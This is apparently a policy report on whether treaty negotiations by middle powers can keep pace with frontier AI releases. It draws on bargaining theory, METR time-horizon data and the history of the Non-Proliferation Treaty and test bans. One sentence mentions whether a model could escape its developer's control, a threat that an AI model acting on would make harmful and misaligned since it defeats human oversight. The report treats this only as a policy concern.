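# Treaty-making timescales and frontier AI release cycles: can middle-power diplomacy keep up?

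## Why treaties take years and how fast frontier AI changes

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that formally consent to it. Treaties on dangerous technologies have generally taken years to negotiate, and often years more to take effect. New frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, now come out within months of each other. By the time diplomats agree on a text, hardly anyone may still be using the models it was written to regulate.

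The mismatch between slow treaty-making and fast AI development is a particular problem for middle powers, which are states with significant diplomatic, economic or technical weight that do not lead the technology. In frontier AI, they include Canada, Sweden, Japan and the United Kingdom. These states cannot order the leading developers to stop, and they seldom have anything to offer that the leading states would accept in exchange for restraint. Their influence on past arms control came largely from preparation and persistence, which take time.

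### How middle powers work

Governments usually build a coalition slowly around a text. A few of them propose a mild resolution to the United Nations General Assembly, then bring it back year after year with firmer wording and more co-sponsors. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), written for the space security think tank Secure World Foundation, draws on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts and a review of ten arms control treaties. It found that negotiators keep going back to these nonbinding votes as a benchmark for what a treaty should contain, above all when talks get difficult.

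Alongside the resolutions, expert groups work on questions that politicians cannot settle in a plenary hall, such as how to define a weapon or how an inspector would recognise one. Once formal talks open, a middle power can offer a compromise text, which is a whole draft that borrows from rival versions, or a bridging proposal, which is wording on a single disputed point that each side can accept without conceding to the other. Chairing the talks also helps a great deal, because most of the real negotiation happens in small groups, and the chair often decides who sits in them and often assembles the final text. According to Bennett, a chair's record of fairness matters more than coming from a neutral country.

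He is less encouraging about what smaller states can do alone. Small states championed several humanitarian treaties, and individual diplomats from such states have greatly advanced negotiations. But poorer delegations struggle to take a meaningful part in technical talks, and the great majority of treaties need a larger state to push them. A broad coalition of minor states is valuable for a treaty that works by making a weapon shameful, since that kind needs as many members as it can get, but a treaty that limits what the strongest states build needs those states to join.

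### From agenda to entry into force

Most arms control instruments take decades to make, Bennett reports, because proposals wait for a political opening that nobody can schedule. The urgency often comes from a horrific use of the weapon or a disaster that seems close. Much of the time a treaty takes is therefore spent waiting, and the technical work officials do in those years lets them act when the opening comes. Officials can prepare drafts for AI now, but their definition of a dangerous model may be out of date within a decade, whereas a definition of a nuclear explosion would still be usable.

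The next step is the negotiating mandate, a decision that authorises a body to draft a particular kind of agreement. Delays at this stage tend to be political. A state that dislikes the likely outcome can argue for years about whether the agreement should be binding, or which body should draft it, before delegates discuss any of its articles. This is easy under a consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a decision. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing UN negotiating forum in Geneva, has been deadlocked, and states increasingly go to the General Assembly to get around it.

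Drafting is slow because arms control texts are highly technical, delegates work under instructions from their capitals, and a change to one clause can reopen a bargain struck over another. Adoption, when the negotiators fix the final text, is quick if they can vote but may never happen if they need consensus.

States then sign the treaty, but a signature is legally a statement of intent. A state normally becomes bound through ratification, its formal consent, which usually requires approval at home. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines the gap between signature and ratification in a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which covers international sales of conventional weapons, had the largest gap in absolute terms, with 33 signatories that had not ratified it, although the figure in current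 UN records is 25. The United States was one of the 33, and in 2019 President Trump announced that it was withdrawing its signature.

The researchers found no statistically significant relation between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or the choice between a bilateral and a multilateral format, although they had expected poorly designed or intrusive treaties to fare worse. If anything, treaties with more demanding verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers instead attribute the delay to domestic politics, citing the two-thirds majority that the US Senate requires and, in China, strategic calculation and bargaining among ministries. That explanation cannot be inferred from the null result and rests on case histories and earlier literature. The whole analysis was also produced in a two-day research sprint. Still,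 they make a convincing point that the longer a treaty waits between signature and ratification, the more likely it is that a new government with different views will take office.

A treaty usually enters into force, meaning it begins to bind its parties, only after a set number of states have ratified it. If the text also names particular states that must ratify, any one of them can delay the treaty for everyone.

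### Why states hold out

Procedure explains only part of the delay, because states also stall on purpose. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) argued that they have most reason to stall when they expect to deal with each other far into the future. Earlier theorists had argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepted that it helps states keep agreements, but argued that it also makes agreements harder to reach.

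His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but state 1 likes deal x better and state 2 likes deal y. Each holds out, paying a cost for as long as there is no agreement, until one gives in. Only then does cooperation start, along with the temptation to cheat on it. Let x and y also stand for what each deal is worth to state 1 per year, on a scale from 0 to 1, with state 2 receiving the remainder. Let c₁ and c₂ be the yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the discount rate, the rate at which leaders mark down future benefits. If neither side gives in at the outset, the expected wait is

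(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

As r shrinks, meaning that leaders care more about the distant future, the wait grows without limit. Two things drive this. The better deal pays out year after year, so a patient state values it enormously, and a patient state also loses little by conceding next year instead of today. Fearon's own illustration sets x at 1, y at 0, both costs at 5 and the discount rate at 10% a year. The expected wait is then one year, and the states agree within that year about 63% of the time. Halve the discount rate, and the expected wait doubles to two years while the chance of agreement in the first year drops to about 39%. (These figures belong to the slowest equilibrium of the game; in others one side may give way immediately.)

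The same reasoning applies to agreements with a limited life. If the gains from cooperating will end after a fixed period, the parties have less reason to spend part of it haggling, so they agree sooner on average. This is why central banks can quickly arrange a joint currency intervention, while states founding a permanent regime have reason to fight over every clause.

Fearon acknowledged that his result depends on assuming that only two deals are available. When states can propose any division, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others predict the same long standoffs, and there is no clear theoretical reason to expect one over the other. He also named causes of delay unrelated to patience: complexity, scientific disagreement, and the time leaders need to build support at home. His empirical evidence was preliminary and came mostly from case studies in which negotiators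 struggled more over who would back down than over the fear of cheating.

The model is still useful for thinking about middle powers. In it, the state that suffers least without an agreement can hold out longest and is more likely to get its way. A middle power that wants limits on AI more than the leading states do therefore starts from a weak position, but it can give them more deals to choose from. Fearon observed that leaders may find new offers hard to produce because each one needs a new consensus among ministries and interest groups. An outside state that brings a workable compromise text spares them some of that work and moves the talks away from a choice between only two deals, where standoffs are worst.

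How the argument applies to AI depends on what governments believe. If they expect any rule to be out of date within two or three years, they have little reason to fight over its wording, and a short-term agreement should come faster than a permanent one. If they believe that whoever leads at signing will stay ahead for decades, they have reason to negotiate the terms at length. The model also holds those beliefs fixed, while states' interests can shift during talks. A short-lived deal can also be hard to enforce. Fearon's condition for an enforceable agreement is harder to meet when violations take longer to detect and when the gain from cheating is larger. A fast-moving technology plausibly raises that gain, since a few months of undetected work produce more progress.

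### How often new models appear

The release cycle is the time between one frontier model and the same developer's next one. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, tests AI models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated log of those it has measured. The table lists the main models in that log from two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

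| Date METR added the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| 16 April 2025 | | o3 |
| 6 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
| 30 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| 19 November 2025 | | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| 19 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| 4 February 2026 | | GPT-5.2 |
| 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 10 April 2026 | | GPT-5.4 |
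| 8 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | |

The median gap is 77 days for each company, or about two and a half months. The gaps are measured between the dates on which METR published its measurements, which can be weeks after a model's release, so no single gap is very reliable. Over a year the lags should roughly cancel out. If anything, the median is too long, because METR skips some models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not yet measured. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which closely matches the estimate. At that rate, each company would replace its leading model about fourteen times during a three-year negotiation.

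The number of releases is a poor measure of how much the models changed, though, because developers choose their own version numbers and may use a new one for a large improvement or a small one.

### How much capability changes during a negotiation

METR measures the change by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as the human time rises. In the standard version, the logarithm of those odds is α − β × log₂(t), where t is the human time in minutes and α and β are fitted for each model. The odds are even when this expression is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.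 A model with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person, and it cannot reliably do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed on another third.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026), which enlarged its task set in January. More recently, it has doubled every four months on METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

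If that pace holds through a negotiation lasting D months, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(D/4)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it would double nine times over three years of talks. At the signing it would be about 500 times as long as on the day talks opened (2^9 = 512).

This growth factor is very sensitive to the doubling time. With the older figure of seven months, it is about 35 over three years. Even a 10% error around four months spreads the result from roughly 290 to 1,020. An error of that size is realistic. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people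 would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It also extrapolates to task lengths that nobody has measured. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, and five hundred times that is about three years of full-time work. METR has had trouble measuring much shorter tasks. In January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. In May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which is partly why it built new ones. But cautious forecasts have also been wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the horizon for Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and she judged that her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

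A time horizon five hundred times longer does not mean a model is five hundred times more capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so none can show how much better one model is than another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, make a narrower version of the point using METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models and compared that with how long people took. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

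The tasks are also a special kind of work. Most involve software, and they come with full instructions and answers that a program can score. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

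*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts implied. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of a separate capability index into time horizons, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. This suggests that diplomats should treat the five-hundredfold figure as an upper range for messy work.

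Above all, the time horizon does not measure danger. Negotiators would want to know whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and a longer horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence about either.

### Which pace a treaty has to match

Whether a treaty can keep up with frontier AI depends on what it regulates. A rule that names particular models, or fixes a technical specification that current models share, can be outdated by the next release. A rule about what models can do has to keep up with their capabilities. Rules about how hospitals, courts or armies use AI only have to keep up with how quickly those institutions adopt it, which is often much slower.

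In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in the models, will limit how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still pass clinical trials, which take years. They also see a growing gap between how models perform on tasks with checkable answers and how they perform on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by two of the three, argued that in safety-critical fields the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention.

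If they are right, treaty-makers have more time than the release calendar suggests. A convention on AI in policing or medicine could take five years and still arrive while most affected institutions were working out what to do. Their own advice, though, is to put more weight on making societies resilient than on keeping the technology in few hands, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

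Some risks, however, arise before wide adoption. A model can help make a weapon even if only a small group uses it. A model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company that built it, perhaps before the public has heard of it, and no hospital board or ministry has to approve its use. There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up research in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

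This means that slow adoption gives no protection against the risk from automating AI research, though it does not refute Kapoor and his colleagues, who take such automation seriously and want better tests of it. A treaty meant to address the risk would have to cover work inside a handful of companies, which middle powers are badly placed to see. METR had unusual access by agreement with Anthropic, but the company still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An expert group of diplomats from countries without a leading developer would presumably see less.

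## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. The other members agree not to make or acquire them, and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear industry. In exchange, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate on disarmament.

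The idea of a non-proliferation treaty reached the United Nations in October 1958, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. Of those nearly eleven and a half years, governments spent almost seven reaching a first draft, just under three agreeing on a text, and 20 months ratifying it. Reference works often date the negotiation from 1965 to 1968, as Nonpro Archive's *Eighteen Nation Disarmament Commission Repository* (2023) does, but those years cover only the drafting.

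### From an Irish proposal to rival drafts

In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, submitted a draft resolution on nuclear disarmament to the General Assembly's political committee, and Ireland proposed new versions in the following years. The United States was initially unenthusiastic because a separate agreement on proliferation might interfere with NATO's nuclear defences. It reluctantly supported the 1959 version and voted against the 1960 one, which Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway supported, unlike most of their allies. These details come from the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history. It relies on American cables and memoranda up to December 1967, so it covers U.S. thinking very well but mostly describes other governments as American diplomats saw them.

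In 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution that contained the core of the later treaty. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive, the Irish mission worded the resolution to avoid the question of nuclear sharing within alliances, and used adoption by acclamation to get around French objections. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* recounts that Aiken believed only the nuclear powers could build a global agreement, and that both superpowers had an interest in one.

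The resolution passed unanimously because its wording was vague, but the vagueness postponed the main dispute. The United States read the resolution as allowing a joint NATO nuclear force, and the Soviet Union read it as forbidding one.

The matter then went to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the two superpowers had set up and jointly chaired. The committee, which also discussed nuclear test bans, had five NATO members, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France refused to take its seat. Attempts to create working groups failed, so discussions took place in full sessions, occasional informal meetings and, most importantly, private meetings between the two chairmen. The committee therefore lacked the small expert groups in which middle powers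 are usually most effective.

The United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own on 24 September. From then until April 1968 the committee spent little time on other arms control measures, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009).

### The dispute over NATO's nuclear weapons

The United States already kept nuclear weapons on allied territory and was promoting a multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships that participating members would jointly own and crew. The Soviet Union objected that the force would bring West Germany closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. In December 1964 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American counterpart, Dean Rusk, that Moscow would regard the force in any form as a "hostile act".

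Washington gave the fleet priority through 1964. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which conducted most of the negotiations, warned that this was dangerous. If India, Israel or Sweden began building weapons, it argued, West Germany would no longer be content with a share in a NATO force, and the world might soon have ten nuclear powers and later twenty. The State Department did not want to upset West Germany, which said it would sign only once the force existed. Rusk was not sure that the United States should keep opposing proliferation. In November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test, he suggested to colleagues that there might be situations in which Japan and India should have their own weapons. Some of the delay before 1965 therefore arose because the United States, the strongest state in the talks, had not decided what it wanted, rather than from procedure.

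The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history (copy held by the LBJ Presidential Library, 2025) places the breakthrough between September 1966 and August 1967. By August 1966 William Foster, the agency's director, was advising Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a jointly owned nuclear force did not look feasible and that the United States should not sacrifice the treaty to an unrealistic option. A month later the West German chancellor said his government was not pressing for shared ownership of nuclear weapons for now, although it still wanted a say in nuclear defence.

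American and Soviet negotiators then drafted a clause that banned transfers to states "individually or collectively" with other members of an alliance. Washington rejected it because it amounted to publicly renouncing nuclear sharing, which would be too politically damaging in West Germany. On 5 December 1966 the Soviet side settled on wording that did not mention alliances. Under it, nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever".

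The clause agreed in 1966 ruled out joint ownership of warheads. It listed only what was forbidden, as Gromyko had asked, so it did not affect American weapons in Europe that stayed under American control, or allied consultation on how to use them. When the Americans handed over their interpretation in April 1967, the Soviet negotiator answered that Moscow would not be bound by it, but he did not formally contest its content. Canada had suggested wording in 1965 that would neither forbid nor permit a joint force, and Foster's agency had liked it. The 1966 clause used much the same idea, but the superpowers negotiated the wording in secret, without Canada.

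### The dispute over inspections

Once the question of alliances was settled, the main obstacle was safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping checks that show whether anyone is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. American officials wanted every non-nuclear member to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or an equivalent body, and believed the Senate would insist on it. Their allies objected in 1965 that compulsory inspection of only the non-nuclear states would look discriminatory, so the first American draft only asked members to cooperate. The first Soviet draft had no safeguards. In late 1966, however, the Soviet Union demanded IAEA inspection for all non-nuclear members.

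This brought it into conflict with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which had its own inspectors. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted to protect Euratom's role. The Soviet Union saw Euratom inspections as members of one military bloc inspecting each other. The United States proposed a three-year transition, which Soviet negotiators refused.

The superpowers decided to publish a partial draft rather than wait. They agreed on it by 7 June 1967, but Moscow then delayed it for weeks, apparently because of the Middle East war. On 24 August they submitted identical texts with the safeguards article left blank. West Germany and Italy had opposed this but gave way.

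Belgium had proposed a solution in July. Under its text, each non-nuclear state would sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA "either individually or in association with other States". The Euratom countries could then negotiate as a group and delay ratifying the treaty until they had an agreement they liked. A Soviet diplomat told the British that some of the Belgian ideas might be useful. Belgium could not get its partners to meet, because West Germany would attend only if France did and France refused. The final treaty still included Belgium's idea, letting states conclude their agreements individually or together with others.

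On 18 January 1968, President Johnson announced that the superpowers had a complete text with an agreed safeguards article (*Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, 1968). After further amendments in the General Assembly in May, the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. It could enter into force only after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states ratified it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2016), the US Senate approved it only after Richard Nixon succeeded Johnson, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. West Germany and Italy did not ratify it until 1975.

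### What the other governments obtained

The superpowers had settled the basic prohibitions between themselves by the end of 1966 and then refused to reopen them. Other governments had their main chance to change the published text between August 1967 and May 1968. The table, based on the State Department history and the final treaty, shows what happened to their principal requests.

| Request | Made by | Result |
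|---|---|---|
| Duty to negotiate on disarmament | Mexico, with stronger versions from Brazil, Burma, India and Romania | Accepted in Article VI, without a list of measures |
| Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Mexico and Nigeria | Accepted in Article IV, in weaker terms |
| Access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico | Accepted in Article V |
| Right to create regional nuclear-free zones | Mexico | Accepted in Article VII |
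| Reviews every five years | Japan and Romania | Accepted in Article VIII, if a majority asks |
| Limited duration | Italy, West Germany and Switzerland | Partly accepted in Article X |
| Gradual safeguards on the nuclear powers too | Sweden | Refused |
| Ban on weapons manufacture by all parties | India | Refused |
| Right to develop peaceful nuclear explosives | Brazil | Refused |
| Security guarantees in the treaty | Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Arab Republic | Refused |

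Mexico had the most success with its amendments. They were separate articles that left the treaty's prohibitions unchanged, and the superpowers could weaken their wording rather than reject them. In the disarmament article, Mexico wanted each nuclear power to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a test ban, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles. The Americans did not want the article to name any particular measure, least of all a test ban, and they extended the duty to negotiate from the nuclear powers to all parties. The Americans also wanted any agreements to be "verifiable", but the Soviet side objected, so the text referred to "effective measures" instead and left out verification. The resulting article required parties to negotiate in good faith but set no deadline. Similarly, Mexico's "duty to contribute" to other countries' peaceful nuclear programmes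 became a duty to "cooperate in contributing".

India asked for much more. It wanted the ban on making weapons to cover every country, inspections for all parties, and a credible security guarantee against China. It got none of these and never joined. Sweden's disarmament negotiator, Alva Myrdal, wanted to tie the treaty to a test ban and a halt to the production of weapons material, but accepted that there was little chance of either.

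The non-aligned members resented how the chairmen treated them. They began submitting amendments in September 1967 and had received almost no response by mid-November. A Swedish delegate told the Americans that the frustration was deep and growing. Moscow was responsible for much of the silence. It did not want to publish the agreed changes before the safeguards article was finished because it feared this would invite requests for more changes.

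The non-aligned states' influence went beyond the amendments. In 1965 they had sponsored a General Assembly resolution that called for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and both superpowers voted for it. The later demand for a disarmament article therefore rested on a principle the superpowers had already accepted. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, non-nuclear states would have refused to renounce the bomb without the disarmament commitment. This is plausible for several states that had some prospect of building one, but probably too strong for those that had none.

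### Why the treaty had a 25-year term

Both superpowers wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how several European governments thought this reckless for a young technology. A West German official feared that the treaty would stop his country's industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland, which was not on the committee, wrote that an unlimited commitment was hardly conceivable in a field whose development was so "rapid and unpredictable". Italy's representative compared it to an "iron corset" that might burst.

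In October 1967 Italy proposed that the treaty run for a number of years still to be decided, then renew itself for every party that had not given notice. Italian officials had mentioned 15 or 20 years, and West Germany preferred five to ten. Rusk had warned the Italians that Moscow would probably not accept less than 25, and Soviet delegates said informally that anything shorter was not worth considering. Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the negotiations Onderco uses, suggests that the 25-year figure, which nobody seems to have calculated, reflected the age of the nuclear era, then barely 25 years old.

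Italy secured a date for deciding how long the treaty would continue, but not an easier way to leave. Article X provides for a conference after 25 years, which decides by majority whether the treaty continues indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. A state that dislikes the outcome can leave only under the general withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice and extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests. Italy later tried to bring back the easier exit, and Rusk complained to its foreign minister that the United States had already met all Italian demands.

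Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, built a formal model of why states accept such terms and used this treaty as her case study. In the model, states expect to gain from an agreement but learn how the gains are divided between them only through experience with it. A limited term lets them sign now and renegotiate once they know more, so it becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the division grows. Noise, meaning changes in a state's fortunes that the agreement did not cause, makes a limited term less attractive. When there is a lot of noise, a few years of experience reveal little, so renegotiation is less valuable.

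A standard formula from statistics, much simpler than Koremenos's model, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the treaty has a fixed but unknown effect on a state, with variance s², and that noise with variance v² hides this effect each year. After n years, the share of the original uncertainty that experience has removed is

s² / (s² + v²/n)

If the noise variance is five times the variance of the effect, five years of experience remove half the uncertainty, and 25 years remove about 83%. A review after five years would still rely partly on guesswork.

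The European complaints fit the model well, since these governments worried about how the treaty would affect their industries and security relative to other countries'. The length of the treaty's initial term fits less well, because it came from bargaining over a Soviet minimum. The term was also unusually long. Onderco cites a later study by Koremenos that found an average of five years among security treaties with a limited term. Article X also fits the model less well, because it let the conference extend the treaty but not rewrite it, which falls short of full renegotiation.

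The treaty is close to impossible to amend. An amendment needs approval from a majority of parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board of governors. The American delegation admitted in 1967 that this procedure was so difficult that only a very widely acceptable change could pass. Members can use the five-yearly reviews to complain about how others carry out the treaty, but the reviews cannot alter its terms.

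By the 1995 extension conference, the treaty had 175 parties and the Europeans had dropped their objections, partly because it had not done the harm they feared. Onderco also mentions American military assistance, security guarantees and a growing feeling in Europe that nuclear weapons were undesirable. These other factors are noise, because their effects are hard to separate from those of learning about the treaty itself.

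Opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which argued that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Its members and others discussed several alternatives to indefinite extension. One was to extend the treaty for successive fixed periods, with a majority vote required after each period either to continue it (a "green-light" extension) or to end it (a "red-light" extension). Another was to make extension conditional on progress. The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, alongside new commitments on disarmament. The non-nuclear states gave up the prospect of another vote on extension, which had been their best means of pressing the nuclear powers.

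### Why the rules did not go out of date

When Aiken made his proposal in 1958, three states had nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, both before the drafting of the treaty began. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, counted five nuclear nations in August 1967, and there were still five acknowledged ones in 1970. Israel is harder to count because it has never confirmed having the bomb. Some historians date its first usable device to 1967, while the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) lists it among the five countries that developed nuclear weapons after the treaty was signed. US intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. How much of the difference between that figure and the number that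 did is due to the treaty remains open to debate.

Nuclear weapons improved quickly. China went from its first nuclear test to its first test of a thermonuclear weapon, a far more powerful type, in under three years. But every nuclear weapon built so far has needed fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain the chain reaction, though better designs may need less. Fissile material is difficult to produce, and inspectors can weigh it and account for it.

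When the Soviet side complained that the American safeguards article covered nuclear materials and not facilities, Foster replied that only the materials could be made into weapons. A new kind of reactor therefore falls under the same rule as soon as it contains nuclear material. The negotiators treated explosives similarly. Several countries at the time hoped to use nuclear charges to dig canals or harbours, and Brazil wanted non-nuclear states to be free to develop them. The Americans argued that such devices were indistinguishable from weapons, so the treaty also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose or design.

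The treaty lasted partly because it left out things that were changing fast. It covers bombs and warheads but not the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. It also sets no limit on the number of weapons the nuclear powers may build. By one estimate, the US and Soviet arsenals later reached a combined 60,000 to 80,000 warheads.

Inspection also became harder, although the basic rule stayed valid. In 1964 the American arms control agency was already worried about gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium in plants that are easier to conceal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, notes that an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002. The treaty also has no formal provisions for punishing violators, so what follows a discovery is uncertain. Koremenos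 (2011) argues that states sometimes leave out such provisions deliberately, on the understanding that punishment remains possible.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drafting the NPT took almost three years, and today's leading AI developers would replace their models many times in that period. This comparison can be overstated, since the Swiss and Italians also complained in 1967 that nuclear technology was moving too fast for a lasting commitment. They were right about the speed, but the negotiators had found something to regulate that hardly changed.

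AI has no obvious counterpart to plutonium. The closest is probably the computing power used to train a model, since it requires large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors could in principle count. But developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in a way that a rule on fissile material does not. A trained model's files can also be copied. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that much of AI is likely to be easy to replicate after the initial investment. He also notes that governments kept nuclear weapons under their own control, whereas private companies lead in AI. A government that signs an AI treaty would have to enforce it on companies whose work it may not fully understand.

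Like the NPT, an AI treaty could forbid certain uses or capabilities without describing the technology. That would help it remain applicable as new models are released, but inspectors would still need to decide whether a given model violated it, and the results of AI capability tests are far easier to dispute than the detection of a nuclear explosion. Wasil and colleagues conclude that AI agreements may need governing bodies with enough technical expertise to adapt quickly. The IAEA is a partial precedent because it can change how it inspects without changing the NPT. Its board has 35 members, with 13 seats reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election, so middle powers have a regular voice in how it works.

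The nuclear and AI cases differ most in the bargaining position of middle powers. West Germany, Italy, India and Sweden could all plausibly have built a bomb, which made their signatures valuable. The Soviet negotiator called West German membership essential. Few of today's middle powers could threaten to build a frontier model if the leading states ignored them, although some control things the leaders need, such as the Dutch machines used to make the most advanced chips.

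Mexico lacked that kind of leverage but still shaped the text. The superpowers wanted as many members as possible, and Mexico offered them ways to attract non-nuclear states without conceding much. It mostly obtained duties to negotiate and cooperate, while West Germany, Italy and their Euratom partners secured changes to the inspections they would face and to how long the treaty would bind them. If the leading AI states wanted broad membership for a treaty, a middle power could expect a similar chance to shape the text, but it would need to have its amendments ready, since only nine months passed between the first joint draft and the final text in the NPT talks.

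## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids them everywhere, including underground. The NPT dealt mainly with states that did not have the bomb, but supporters of a test ban also hoped to stop the nuclear powers from improving their weapons, because designers are reluctant to rely on a new weapon they have never tested.

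| | 1963 treaty | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Conference on Disarmament, with 61 members by the end |
| Talks opened | 31 October 1958 | January 1994 |
| Text agreed | 25 July 1963 | 10 September 1996 |
| Length of talks | 4 years 9 months, with breaks | 2 years 8 months |
| Ratifications needed | 3 | 44 named states |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1963 | Not in force |
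| Means of checking | Each state's own instruments | 337 monitoring facilities and on-site inspections |

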